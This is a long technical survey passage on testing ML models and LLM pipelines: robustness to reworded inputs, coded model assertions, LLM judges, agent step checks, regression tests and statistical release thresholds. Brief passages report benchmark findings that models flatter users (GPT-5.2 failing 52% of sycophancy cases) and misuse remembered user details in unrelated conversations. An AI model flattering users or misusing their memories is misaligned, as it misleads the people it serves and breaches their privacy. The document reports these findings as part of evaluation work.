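Typing errors can still lower a model's accuracy. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.4 answered 88% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, but only 77% when the questions contained the kind of errors people make on a keyboard. Swapping letters reduced its score by only one point. With its "thinking" mode on, the model lost an average of 14.7 points to keyboard errors across the tasks, the largest drop among the leading models tested. Each test used only 100 questions, and some of the altered questions may have been unreadable.

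*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that judge whether a robot has carried out an instruction, rewording the instruction while keeping the robot's actions the same. Extra reasoning made GPT-5.1's verdicts more consistent but Claude Sonnet 4.6's less consistent. The paper also notes that measured inconsistency rises with the number of rewordings, because each one gives the model another chance to change its verdict. Failure rates from studies that used different numbers of rewordings are therefore hard to compare.

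To separate instability from lack of knowledge, Thomas and Thomas looked only at 43 theorems that every model had judged correctly in their original form. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer on at least one rewording for 18 of them, and DeepSeek V3 did so for 2. But all the theorems in the set were true, so a model that always answered "true" would have looked perfectly reliable.

GPT-5.4 did well on computer code. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026) tested whether it could tell if programmers' changes had broken a program, then altered the code in ways that should not matter. Its performance stayed about the same, and adding comments caused no errors.

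Some newer models also fail at similar rates when test cases are reworded. *PersistBench* (2026) tests whether models misuse what they remember about a user, for example by bringing up a memory in an unrelated conversation. After 50 of the cases were reworded, the failure rate in unrelated conversations went from 36% to 34% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and from 68% to 76% for Gemini 3 Pro. On tests of whether a model flatters the user, GPT-5.2's failure rate stayed at 52%. Different cases may have failed after the rewording, but the similar rates suggest that a test based on rewording alone would miss much of the problem.

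### Faults that no rule covers

Filtering and repetition can improve a team's existing rules, but they cannot reveal a fault that nobody thought to test for. For example, the paper on code changes notes that its good result shows only that the models were stable under the alterations it tried, and that this does not rule out the models having already seen the benchmark during training.

Zheng and colleagues define a metamorphic relation as a necessary condition for correctness, so every correct model satisfies it, but an incorrect model may satisfy it too. Adding more rules reduces the number of incorrect models that pass, but some can still pass. Even proven relations have limits, and *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* includes impossibility results about the errors its tests can detect.

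Missed errors matter most in fairness tests, because people may read a pass as a guarantee that the model is fair. Microsoft's sentiment service passed CheckList's simple identity tests but later labelled "I am a racial minority" as negative.

A model can also pass every test that changes a person's group and still produce very different results for different groups. Suppose a lender's model uses an applicant's district but not their ethnicity. It approves 70% of applicants from the north of a city and 30% from the south. Changing the recorded ethnicity has no effect, so the model's failure rate is 0%. But if 80% of one group's applicants live in the north and 80% of another's live in the south, the model approves 62% of the first group and 38% of the second.

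Whether that difference is unfair depends on why approval rates differ between the districts, for example whether applicants in the south are less likely to repay. To find out, the lender would have to compare approvals and repayments across the two groups. This requires data on real outcomes, which an invariance test does not need or provide.

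## Checks for applications built on language models

Many companies use a large language model (LLM) to repeat one task over many inputs, such as summarising earnings calls or answering customer emails. In these systems, called LLM pipelines, a developer writes a prompt template with gaps. On each run, software fills the gaps with new data and sends the prompt to the LLM.

The output is usually free text, and many different summaries of the same call could all be acceptable. The developer has no stored answer to compare them with, and code often misjudges whether two texts mean the same thing, as the false alarms in invariance tests showed. But the prompt states much of what the developer wants. It may specify a format or length, and content that the output must include or leave out. Code can check many of these requirements regardless of the output's wording, so they make good model assertions.

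### Two short checks

Vir, Shankar and colleagues (2025), in *PROMPTEVALS*, print a financial-analysis prompt that asks for no more than five highlights from a table. If the model writes each highlight as a bullet point, code can count them:

```
import re

def at_most_five_highlights(response):
    bullets = re.findall(r"^\s*[-*•] ", response, flags=re.M)
    return len(bullets) <= 5
```

A response with eight numbered highlights would pass, because the function counts only bullets. The developer should therefore ask for bullets in the prompt and fail any response that has none.

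Other demands depend on the input. Shankar, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SPADE*, describe a film-streaming service that uses an LLM to write each customer a note recommending a film. A note might refer to a film the customer has never watched. If the prompt tells the model to put film titles in double quotation marks, this function catches the error:

```
def cited_films_in_history(example, response):
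    cited = set(re.findall(r'"([^"]+)"', response))
    allowed = set(example["watched"]) | {example["film"]}
    return cited <= allowed
```

The last line requires every cited title to be in the allowed set, which contains the customer's history and the recommended film. The note "You enjoyed *Alien*" is right for one customer and wrong for another, so the check builds a new rule from each customer's record instead of using a fixed list of titles. The limit of five highlights, by contrast, is the same for every table.

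Exact matching can raise false alarms, for example if the model leaves the colon out of "The Godfather: Part II". Missing data can also disable a check without anyone noticing. Shankar and colleagues show a machine-written function that looks up the film's genre and searches for it in the note. If the record has no genre, the function searches for an empty string, which Python finds in every text, so the check always passes.

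### Format errors that hide other errors

Software often needs an LLM's answer as JSON, a text format for structured data. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) ran nine OpenAI and Anthropic models through a three-step question-answering pipeline and checked every output against a schema. Of the 3,997 outputs, 1,126 failed.

In 681 of the failures, the model had wrapped its answer in a code fence, the marks that make text display as code. Only 48% of these outputs passed once the fence was removed. Most of the others had a field that was too long. The original error message did not include this problem because the program that reads JSON had stopped at the fence.

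Some providers can force a model's output to fit a schema. Verma did not test this feature but notes that developers still need their own checks for rules that link several fields, such as a rule that the stated number of facts must equal the number listed.

A format rule can also reject a faithful answer. One model labelled a street address "888_7th_avenue", which failed the check because labels had to start with a letter. The label "building_888_7th_avenue" would have passed, but the task did not specify how to adapt such names.

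### Finding checks in the history of a prompt

Developers often struggle to decide which checks to write. Shankar and colleagues noticed that a prompt's history already contains many of the answers, because developers tend to add an instruction after they see the model make a mistake. Their example for the film service has seven versions, including these changes:

| Version | Change to the prompt | Possible check |
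|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ask for a concise note | The note is concise |
| 4 | Add a limit of 100 words | The note has at most 100 words |
| 6 | Ask for any awards the film has won | The note mentions awards |
| 7 | Forbid references to race and other sensitive attributes | The note contains no such reference |

Their system, SPADE, works in five steps:

1. It compares each version of the prompt with the one before and lists the sentences that the developer added or deleted.
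2. GPT-4 sorts each change by type, such as a length limit or an instruction to include something, and suggests criteria in plain English.
3. GPT-4 writes Python functions for each criterion. A function may put a yes-or-no question to another LLM.
4. The system runs every function on a few dozen outputs that people have labelled good or bad.
5. An optimisation program chooses a small set of functions that catches most of the bad outputs and rejects few good ones.

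The system reads every version of the prompt because developers often delete an instruction to save money but still expect the model to follow it.

Step 3 produces too many functions. For a vague criterion such as "concise", GPT-4 might write one function that allows three sentences, another that allows 25 words and a third that queries an LLM. A pipeline for summarising lectures had ten checks on the lecture's central thesis. Some functions were also plainly wrong. To check that a chatbot avoided unrelated ideas, GPT-4 wrote code that searched the response for phrases such as "unrelated".

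### Choosing the set by integer programming

An output fails if it breaks any of the chosen checks, so the developer has to judge the set as a whole. Shankar and colleagues measure a set's coverage (recall), which is the share of bad outputs it rejects, and its false failure rate, which is the share of good outputs it rejects.

Let xⱼ be 1 if the program chooses check j and 0 if not, and let rᵢⱼ be 1 if check j rejects output i. In slightly simplified notation, the problem is:

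minimise Σⱼ xⱼ

subject to:

- (1/B) · Σ uᵢ ≥ α, summed over the B bad outputs
- (1/G) · Σ zᵢ ≤ τ, summed over the G good outputs
- uᵢ ≤ Σⱼ rᵢⱼxⱼ for every bad output i
- zᵢ ≥ rᵢⱼxⱼ for every good output i and every check j

Every xⱼ, uᵢ and zᵢ must be 0 or 1, which makes this an integer program. uᵢ can be 1 only if a chosen check rejects bad output i, and zᵢ must be 1 if any chosen check rejects good output i. The developer sets the minimum coverage α and the maximum false failure rate τ.

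Suppose a developer has labelled five bad notes and eight good ones, and sets α to 0.8 and τ to 0.25. There are three candidate checks:

- Length rejects bad notes 1, 2 and 3, and good note 1.
- Films rejects bad notes 3 and 4, and good note 2.
- Concise, which asks an LLM, rejects bad notes 1 and 2, and good notes 3 and 4.

| Chosen checks | Bad notes rejected | Good notes rejected | Within both limits? |
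|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 3 of 5 | 1 of 8 | No |
| Films | 2 of 5 | 1 of 8 | No |
| Concise | 2 of 5 | 2 of 8 | No |
| Length and films | 4 of 5 | 2 of 8 | Yes |
| Length and concise | 3 of 5 | 3 of 8 | No |
| Films and concise | 4 of 5 | 3 of 8 | No |
| All three | 4 of 5 | 4 of 8 | No |

The program selects the length and films checks. Each of the three checks rejects at most a quarter of the good notes, so a developer who judged them one at a time would keep all three, which together reject half of the good notes. No set of checks catches bad note 5, so the problem would have no solution if α were 1.

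This method drops any check that catches nothing in the labelled sample, even if it would catch errors later. It would drop a 200-word limit, for instance, if all the labelled notes happened to be short. Shankar and colleagues therefore made a second version that drops a check only if it is inaccurate or redundant. A check is redundant if another check fails whenever it does. For example, "the output is a list with at least two items" makes "the output is a list" redundant.

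The second version minimises the number of chosen checks plus the number of omitted checks that no chosen check makes redundant. Omitting a check that is not redundant therefore does not reduce this total. GPT-4 classified which checks were redundant, and about 82% of the redundancies it reported were real.

### Results on nine pipelines

Shankar and colleagues tested both versions in 2024 on nine pipelines with about 75 labelled outputs each, setting α to 0.6 and τ to 0.25. For comparison, a simple filter kept every check whose own false failure rate was at most 25%. The table gives totals and unweighted averages calculated from their results.

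| Method | Checks kept in all | Average coverage | Average false failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple filter | 235 | 99.7% | 32% |
| Smallest set | 18 | 75% | 12% |
| Smallest set that drops only redundant checks | 168 | 93% | 10% |

The paper's abstract reports 14% fewer checks and 21% fewer false failures for the version in the last row, but both figures are differences in percentage points. The average share of candidate checks kept fell from 56% to 42%, and the average false failure rate fell from 32% to 10%. In relative terms, the system kept 29% fewer checks and cut the false failure rate by about two thirds.

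The largest difference was in a pipeline that suggests outfits. The simple filter kept 67 checks that were each acceptable on their own but together rejected 88% of the good outputs. SPADE kept 40 checks, which together rejected 22%.

These figures probably overstate SPADE's performance, and both error rates could be higher on new data, because the researchers measured the chosen sets on the same labelled outputs they had used to choose them. They also wrote or collected the inputs for eight of the nine pipelines and labelled the outputs themselves.

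### Good and bad criteria

Vir and colleagues built a larger collection of 12,623 criteria, about six for each of 2,087 prompt templates that developers had shared publicly. GPT-4o first drafted the criteria, then added any it had missed, and finally removed any that were wrong, redundant, irrelevant or hard to check.

People checked only samples. In the final lists for 200 prompts, reviewers removed fewer than 0.2 criteria per list on average and added fewer than 0.02. Seeing existing lists may have made the reviewers more likely to agree with them. Vir and colleagues acknowledge that the criteria may not match what each developer intended.

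They give these examples for the financial-analysis prompt:

| Criterion | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| At most five highlights | Good | The prompt asks for it, and it is easy to measure |
| Professional, neutral tone | Good | The prompt asks for it |
| No repeated highlights | Good | It follows from the prompt |
| Highlights are specific | Bad | Vague and hard to measure |
| No grammar or spelling mistakes | Bad | It applies to any text, not to this task |

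The last verdict is debatable, since a bank that sends such summaries to clients would want to catch spelling mistakes. The second criterion is good but hard to code, because no simple function can recognise a professional tone.

Vir and colleagues also trained two small open models to write criteria. The models scored 0.82 for similarity to the reference lists, compared with 0.68 for GPT-4o with a single attempt. But GPT-4o had produced the reference lists through a three-step process, so the scores measure how well the small models imitate those lists, not how useful their criteria are to developers.

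### Testing the checks themselves

Newer models still write poor checks on their first attempt. In *AutoPyVerifier* (2026), Pezeshkpour and Hruschka had five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, write Python functions to predict whether an output was acceptable. In each of 20 rounds, the software compared the predictions with labels, showed the model some of its mistakes and prompted it for improved functions. The software favoured small sets of functions and ended with one to six.

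On IFBench, an instruction-following benchmark, the first drafts had F1 scores between 26 and 41 out of 100, depending on the model. After the search, the scores were between 40 and 82. These are the best runs on the data that guided the search, but the functions did almost as well on answers from a different LLM, scoring between 37 and 80. The search did not improve Claude Haiku 4.5's checks for programming problems, which stayed at 37.8.

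Published checks can have bugs too. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) describes an audit of a benchmark with 36 coded constraints. An LLM reviewed samples of outputs that had narrowly failed, and the researchers confirmed its findings by hand. One function looked for the answer after the first answer marker. Some models had quoted the instructions, including the marker, before they answered, so the function read the wrong text. The bug affected more than 7,500 scored results. Reviewing outputs that narrowly fail takes little effort and can reveal such bugs, but it does not reveal bad outputs that pass.

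### When a second model judges

Code cannot determine whether a note is friendly or whether a summary is faithful to its source, so developers often ask a second LLM to judge such criteria. Code can check that every name and number in a summary also appears in the source, but a summary could pass this check and still attribute one company's profit to another.

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of using GPT-4.1 to check 820 pieces of writing, 429 of which broke at least one instruction. In the first, GPT-4.1 judged the whole output at once. In the second, it judged each instruction separately, and a logic program combined the verdicts. In the third, the full system, it also wrote code for the instructions that code could check, such as word counts, and judged only tone and topic itself.

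| Arrangement | Faulty outputs passed (of 429) | Good outputs rejected (of 391) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain judge | 347 | 2 | 69.1% |
| Separate judgements | 81 | 49 | 84.0% |
| Code and judge | 23 | 18 | 94.8% |

The plain judge missed 81% of the faulty outputs, often because it estimated the number of words instead of counting them. Splitting the task into separate judgements helped even without code, though it also made the model reject more good outputs.

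The benchmark favours checks written in code, because every task included at least one instruction that code could check. In a pipeline where only the tone matters, code would add little. The method also needs a capable model. With GPT-4o mini, the full system did worse than the plain judge because the model misclassified many instructions. For instance, it checked whether a text was about education by searching for the word "education".

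In *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024), nine practitioners preferred code for checking formats, counts and required phrases, and an LLM judge for fuzzy criteria. One liked that an LLM can handle unexpected formatting that would break a coded check. But the practitioners found LLM judges harder to trust, because they could read and correct a short function but not a judge's reasoning. Each judgement also requires another model call, and a small change in the judge's prompt can change its verdicts.

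Some of these problems can be reduced. *Towards a Reliable and Practical Eval Pipeline* (2026) replaces one broad question with a list of yes-or-no questions and trains a small model to turn the answers into a score. This is meant to make different judges agree more often with each other and with people. A team still needs human labels to find out whether its judge is accurate.

### Criteria that change as people read

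Human labels can be unstable. The nine practitioners graded the outputs of an LLM that extracted well-known people and organisations from tweets, marking each as good or bad while software wrote and tested checks. Several changed their criteria as they graded. Two began by rejecting any output that included something other than a proper noun, then decided to accept outputs in which most entries were proper nouns. Others added criteria when they saw a new kind of mistake.

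Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out those criteria by grading. People can also mean different things by the same words. All the participants wanted output without hashtags. For a tweet containing "#Nike", one wanted the model to leave out Nike entirely, while another wanted "Nike" without the symbol. Both received the same function, which searched for the symbol and so suited only the second participant.

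Later studies found the same pattern. In *Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026), twelve practitioners who tested a scoring tool discovered their criteria gradually as they read the model's output. One wanted to add a fixed rule that no essay under 5,000 characters could score above 5, but the prototype could not enforce it. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) describes a field study of an educational chatbot in which experts made their criteria more descriptive during review and disagreed with some of an LLM judge's ratings.

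Drift is a problem for any method that treats labels as fixed, including SPADE. Labels from a project's first week may not reflect what the team wants a month later. A team should therefore read some outputs before writing checks, and regrade old examples when a criterion changes.

Letting people choose the criteria can also make a set of checks smaller and better. Shankar and colleagues compared SPADE with a version that did this, using a pipeline that writes product descriptions. SPADE kept nine checks and caught 49% of the bad outputs, while the other version kept four and caught 73%. Both had a false failure rate of 39%, so neither set was fit to block outputs automatically. On a second pipeline, for medical records, letting people choose the criteria reduced the checks from five to three but did not increase the share of bad outputs caught.

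### Retrying after a failed check

A pipeline can run its checks before the user sees the output and call the model again if one fails. Suppose 90% of outputs are good, and the checks reject 80% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones. Out of every 100 outputs, they reject 8 bad ones and 9 good ones, so more than half of the retries are unnecessary. If each retry is an independent attempt, good outputs rise from 90% to about 98% of what users see, and the pipeline makes about 1.2 model calls for each output shown.

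Retries are rarely independent, because a model that fails on an input is likely to fail on it again. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) points out that a model with its randomness turned off gives the same reply to the same prompt. It recommends including the faulty reply and the rule it broke in the new prompt, limiting the number of attempts, and stopping if the model repeats itself.

*Less Is More* (2026) describes a mobile app that prompts a small model for words of a given length. A message such as "word has 7 letters but we asked for 5" worked much better than repeating the original request. The model often returned the same word, so the developers also had to list the rejected words.

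Su and colleagues tested two kinds of feedback on nine writing tasks that GPT-4.1 had failed. When they explained which instruction the model had broken, it fixed all nine within five attempts. When they said only that the output had failed, it fixed five within three attempts and one on the eleventh, but had not fixed the other three after 15. Detailed feedback therefore mattered mainly for the harder tasks. The sample is small, and the same software that gave the feedback also decided when an output was fixed.

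When a check fails, the content of the feedback seems to matter more than its format. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026) recommends reporting the location of the failure, the actual result and the expected result. In tests on 50 text-based games, ordinary sentences worked nearly as well as labelled fields containing the same information. When the feedback was only a raw error message, raising the limit from four calls to eight brought no improvement.

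An error message can't help a model fix an error that the check missed. When Verma's pipeline rejected fenced outputs, the message mentioned the fence but not the overlong field inside it, so a model could fix the fence and fail again. A pipeline can avoid this by removing the fence automatically, running every check and reporting all the failures together. Retries also increase the number of model calls. Verma's pipeline needed at least three calls per question, and Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 3.04 while Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 7.96.

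### Rules for the steps an agent takes

An LLM agent works in a loop. The model chooses a tool (such as a database search), the software runs it, and the model reads the result and decides what to do next. The wording of the final answer may vary, but a log records each tool and its inputs exactly, so code can check them.

Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026), in *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, describe such tests at BMW and Amazon Web Services. In one test of a prototype assistant for drivers, a customer asks to change a phone number. A simplified version of the check is:

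```
def phone_number_updated(steps, customer, number):
    wanted = {"customer": customer, "phone": number}
    return any(s["tool"] == "update_customer"
               and s["input"] == wanted for s in steps)
```

The same function works if the customer writes in German or Chinese, because the tool call should be identical. But the function would also pass an agent that changed a second customer's number by mistake, so the developer should add a rule that forbids any other update.

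To make tests repeatable, Kohl and colleagues can replace the LLM with a stand-in that returns scripted replies. They use it to steer a conversation to a chosen point and then switch to the real model. The scripted part tests the software around the model, not the model's decisions. The researchers report that developers found the causes of failures faster, but their evaluation was qualitative. They did not measure how many errors the tests found or how much time the tests saved.

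*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) provides a language for rules about the order of an agent's steps. For example, G(search → F cite) means that after every search, the agent must eventually cite something. Other rules limit the number of calls or require every file name and number in the answer to appear in a tool's result. The last rule can detect an agent that answers from memory, even if the answer is right.

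The software can also check a tool call before it runs. Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on tasks with a prescribed procedure. Blocking a forbidden call and warning the model, which could then insist on the call, improved compliance for five of the seven but raised the share of correct answers by only about two percentage points on average. Ending the run after repeated violations was the worst option for four models, because it gave them no chance to recover. Some rules, such as a requirement that the agent cite its source, cannot be enforced this way because a violation is certain only when the run ends. Rules about order are also risky for open-ended tasks, where several sequences of steps may be valid.

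LLM judges can also check logs. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared three of them with human labels on 200 runs of coding agents. The judges agreed well with people on specific questions, such as which files an agent had read, but struggled to decide whether the agent had followed its instructions, which required tracking every action through a long log.

A log can also help developers prevent an old failure from returning. Running an agent again rarely reproduces the same sequence of steps, so a developer cannot easily tell whether a change has fixed the fault. *Chronicle* (2026) describes a tool that replays the recorded results for most steps and runs new code only at the steps the developer wants to test. On six recorded failures, full replay reproduced each run exactly 20 times without calling a model. Partial replays failed on the faulty code and passed once the researchers fixed it.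 Six cases are too few to show how well the method works in general, but each gave the developers a test they could rerun after each later change.

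## Fitting the tests into model development

A test is most useful if developers rerun it after every change. Some tests take milliseconds and others need a fully trained model, so teams spread them over several stages.

### One version from code change to release

Suppose a developer at a shop rewrites the code that cleans up reviews before the sentiment model reads them, and then retrains the model. The checks could run in this order:

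| Stage | What runs | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Code change | Unit tests and a small suite of model tests | Merging faulty code |
| Before training | Checks on the data, output shapes and output ranges | A wasted training run |
| After training | Metrics and the full suite | Releasing a worse model |
| Release | A loading test, then a small share of live traffic | A fault that reaches every user |
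| Live use | Model assertions on real outputs | A fault that nobody notices |

At the first stage, the developer runs the small suite on the current model with the new code around it. If the new code strips apostrophes, the model receives "wasnt" instead of "wasn't", and the negation tests may start to fail. Retraining might fix this, but the developer learns of the problem before starting a training run.

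The suite has to be small because developers change code many times a day. If the model takes 50 milliseconds per review, 500 pairs of reviews take 50 seconds and 100,000 pairs take nearly three hours. But a small suite is more likely to miss a fault. If a fault affects 2% of possible cases, a suite of 50 cases has a 36% chance of missing it. Google's *Production ML systems*, a guide for developers, recommends running fast tests on every new version while slow ones run continuously in the background.

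After training, the team runs its metrics and the full test suite. *The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017), a list of 28 tests based on experience at Google, recommends that an automated system then either "bless" or veto the model.

A model can pass every test and still fail to run on the server, for example because the server's software is older than the training code. Google therefore advises trying the model in an isolated copy of the server first. Breck and colleagues also recommend a "canary" release, in which the new model handles a small fraction of traffic alongside the old one. The team increases that fraction if the new model works well and restores the old model if it doesn't.

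Once the model is live, model assertions run on its outputs much as they would on a stored log. Another useful rule is that an input should have the same value in training and in live use for the same example, since separate programs often calculate the two. Breck and colleagues found that such mismatches had caused problems for many Google teams, yet the test for them was one of the least used.

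### Checks before training

A developer can catch many mistakes in the training code before the model has learned anything. Jordan lists several such checks. For a sentiment model with three labels, three of them look roughly like this in Python:

```
def check_before_training(model, loss, train_step, texts, labels):
    p = model(texts)
    assert p.shape == (len(texts), 3)
    assert (p >= 0).all() and abs(p.sum(axis=1) - 1).max() < 1e-5
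    before = loss(p, labels)
    train_step(texts, labels)
    assert loss(model(texts), labels) < before
```

The first assertion requires three numbers for each text. The second requires them to be probabilities that add up to 1. The last checks that a single training step reduces the loss, the penalty that training is meant to minimize.

*Beyond Accuracy: An Empirical Study on Unit Testing in Open-source Deep Learning Projects* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes a bug that the last assertion would catch. A programmer's model for predicting match results reported zero loss and 100% accuracy, with no error message. The model had only one output, and the programmer had used a function that scales outputs to add up to 1. The output was therefore always 1 and the loss always 0, so no training step could reduce the loss.

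The last assertion can also fail on correct code if the training step is too large, or if the model has random components that change between the two measurements. The developer should use a small step and switch off the randomness. Google suggests a weaker test that takes one step on random data and checks only that the step finishes without an error. This finds faulty calls to the software library but would miss the bug in the match predictor. Breck and colleagues also suggest a stronger test, which trains the model on a few examples until it has memorised them. If the model can't do this, something is probably wrong with the training code.

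Jordan also recommends checking for leakage between the training and validation data. If the same review appears in both sets, the model may get it right from memory, and its accuracy will look too high. Finding identical reviews takes a line or two of code, but finding near-copies takes looser matching.

### The real model or a stand-in

Programmers often test code that depends on something slow, such as a database, by replacing the slow part with a mock, a stand-in that returns fixed answers. Microsoft's *Testing Data Science and MLOps Code* recommends mocking models too, so that developers can run unit tests all the time.

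Yan argues in *Don't Mock Machine Learning Models In Unit Tests* (2024) that the important tests need the real model because it contains the learned logic. In one example, two models check whether one text is consistent with another, but Google's model uses class 1 to mean "consistent" and Meta's uses class 2. If a developer switches models and tests the program with a mock, the mock will return whichever number the developer expects, so the test will pass even if the program misreads every answer from the real model.

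A mock is no use at all for an invariance test. One that always returns 0.9 would pass every time.

In practice the two recommendations are fairly close. Microsoft accepts that some tests have to load the real model and suggests marking them as long-running, so developers can skip them in routine runs. Yan also marks slow tests and runs them only when needed, such as before merging new code into the shared version. Yan checks output shapes on a model with random parameters, which avoids downloading the trained ones.

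The main drawbacks of using the real model are the time and hardware it requires. Some models have billions of parameters and don't fit on a laptop, and even smaller ones can be slow to load. A team can save some time by loading the model once for the whole suite.

### From a user's complaint to a permanent test

Suppose a customer complains that the shop's model has marked the review "Not bad at all!" as negative. The team can turn the complaint into a permanent test:

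1. Run the review through the current model to confirm the error.
2. Try variants such as "not terrible" and "wasn't bad" to see how far the fault extends.
3. Write the variants up as a minimum functionality test, and keep some of them out of the training data.
4. Retrain the model, and check that the test fails on the old version and passes on the new one.
5. Add the test to the suite, with a note of the complaint that led to it.

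Software engineers call this a regression test. Jordan recommends the same for faults developers find when they read through a model's worst mistakes, because the test then checks every future version for those faults.

In ordinary software, a single saved input may be enough, since a corrected line of code stays corrected until somebody edits it. Retraining a model can change every parameter, so an old fault can return even if nobody has touched anything related to it. A model may also get one sentence right by luck, so the team needs the variants.

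A test should store the correct answer rather than the answer an earlier model gave. Breck and colleagues warn against "golden tests", which train a model partway and compare the result with a saved one. Small, harmless changes in training can break such a test, and the failure gives little clue to the cause. Developers then tend to update the saved result without investigating the failure.

### Absolute limits and comparison with the previous model

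Even a good model fails some tests, so the team has to decide how many failures to accept before it rejects a new version.

Breck and colleagues suggest two kinds of limit for important subsets of the data. An absolute limit might require an error rate below 5%. A change limit might allow the rate to rise by less than one percentage point from the previous release. Both kinds work just as well for failure rates.

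Each limit catches problems that the other misses. If a model's failure rate starts at 2% and rises by 0.9 points with every release, it never exceeds the change limit, but it exceeds the absolute limit after four releases, when it reaches 5.6%. If the rate jumps from 0.5% to 4.5% in one release, it stays within the absolute limit but exceeds the change limit, and a ninefold increase probably means that something has broken.

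Common tools support both kinds. In TensorFlow's *The Evaluator TFX Pipeline Component*, the software compares a new model with the latest approved one, and ignores the change limit on the first run because there is nothing to compare with. MLflow has a setting for the minimum improvement a new model must show. That makes sense for a team's main metric but is too strict for most tests, where it is enough that the model doesn't get worse.

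### Ten failures or twenty

Suppose the team runs the old and new models on the same 500 pairs of reviews, where the two reviews in each pair differ only in a name. The old model fails on 10 pairs and the new one on 20. The new model's failure rate of 4% is within the 5% limit, but the rise of two percentage points exceeds the change limit. Before rejecting the new model, the team wants to know whether the rise could be due to chance.

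One approach treats the results as two independent samples of 500. The average failure rate is 3%, so the difference in standard errors is:

z = (0.04 − 0.02) / √(0.03 · 0.97 · 2/500) ≈ 1.85

This is below 1.96, the usual cut-off for significance at the 5% level, so the team might dismiss the rise as chance. But the samples are not independent, because both models saw the same pairs. The team can learn more by comparing the results pair by pair:

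| | New model passes | New model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old model passes | 478 | 12 |
| Old model fails | 2 | 8 |

The models got the same result on 486 pairs, which give no information about which model is worse. On the other 14, the new model introduced 12 failures and repaired 2. If neither model were worse, each of these 14 changes would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 is:

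p = 2 · (91 + 14 + 1) / 2¹⁴ ≈ 0.013

The numbers in brackets are the numbers of ways to get 12, 13 or 14 heads from 14 tosses, and the 2 allows for an equally uneven split in the other direction. Statisticians call this the exact McNemar test. The rise is now significant at the 5% level, although the failure totals are the same as before.

The p-value depends on how many failures the models share. If the new model had repaired all 10 old failures and introduced 20 others, the totals would still be 10 and 20, but p would be about 0.10. A team therefore needs to store the result for each pair as well as the total.

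The p-value is also too small if all 12 new failures come from one template and reflect a single fault. A team that tests 40 rules at the 5% level should expect up to two false alarms per release on average, even if nothing has changed.

A significant result shows that this trained model is worse on such pairs, but not that the code change caused the decline. Breck and colleagues note that training twice on the same data often gives different answers on individual examples, even when overall performance is the same. To find out whether the code change is the cause, the team could train each version several times and compare the averages.

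### Tolerances from repeated runs

Developers can also use repeated training runs to set a tolerance. *Automated Assertion Generation and Regression Testing for Machine Learning Notebooks* (Yao, Nimje and colleagues, 2026) presents NBTest, a tool that does this for notebooks, which are documents that combine blocks of code with their results. Data scientists often develop models in notebooks but rarely write tests for them.

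The software finds the places where a notebook loads data, defines a model or measures its performance. It then runs the whole notebook 30 times with different random seeds, records the values, and writes assertions that future runs should satisfy. For a value that varies, such as accuracy, it calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ and uses Chebyshev's inequality:

P(|X − μ| ≥ kσ) ≤ 1/k²

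The inequality holds for any distribution with a finite variance, so the developer doesn't need to know how the accuracy is distributed. To be 99% confident that an ordinary run will pass, the developer sets 1/k² to 0.01, which gives k = 10. This is very cautious. If accuracy averages 80% with a standard deviation of half a point, the assertion accepts anything between 75% and 85%, and a drop to 76% would go unnoticed.

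Yao and colleagues ran the tool on 585 notebooks from Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, and it produced 21,542 assertions. They then planted faults in the notebooks, such as extreme values in the data or a missing layer in a neural network. The table shows how the results changed with the confidence level.

| Confidence | Assertions that passed on unchanged notebooks | Planted faults caught | Failures unrelated to the fault (estimated) |
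|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 96.93% | 82% | 13.4% |
| 0.7 | 98.58% | 78% | 7.1% |
| 0.99 | 100.00% | 72% | 0.5% |
| 0.999 | 100.00% | 71% | 0.4% |

Yan quotes a reader who argued that tight limits produce so many meaningless failures that people learn to ignore them, that loose limits check nothing, and that a compromise has both problems. In the notebooks, raising the confidence from 0.5 to 0.99 removed nearly all the meaningless failures and lowered detection by only 10 points. But about 85% of the assertions check the data, which varies little between runs. The objection is stronger for model performance, where assertions at 0.99 caught only 10% of the faults planted in the data and 37% of those planted in the code.

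The researchers also applied assertions from the latest version of each notebook to 531 older versions, and at least one assertion failed in 370 of them (70%). They count these as regressions caught, but many may be deliberate changes, because typical differences included dropping different columns or using a different number of decision trees. NBTest assumes that the version it runs on is correct, so its assertions detect differences from that version rather than errors. A developer still has to write any rule about how the model should behave.

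Generating the assertions took an average of 1.57 hours per notebook. For a model that takes a day to train, 30 runs would take a month of computing. Yao and colleagues plan to reduce this time by collecting values from a project's routine test runs. The developers of SHAP, a popular tool for explaining models' predictions, have added NBTest to their automatic checks.

### How common such tests are

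In 2017, Breck and colleagues reported a survey of several dozen teams at Google, a company with a strong testing culture. None of their 28 recommended tests was used by more than 80% of the teams.

Tests were rarer in open-source projects. Wang and colleagues examined 9,129 deep-learning projects and found that 68% had no unit tests. The true share may be higher, because they counted a project as having tests if any Python file had "test" in its name or path, even if the file was a "test.py" script that only measured accuracy. The projects came from a website that links research papers to their code, and many researchers never intend to maintain their code.

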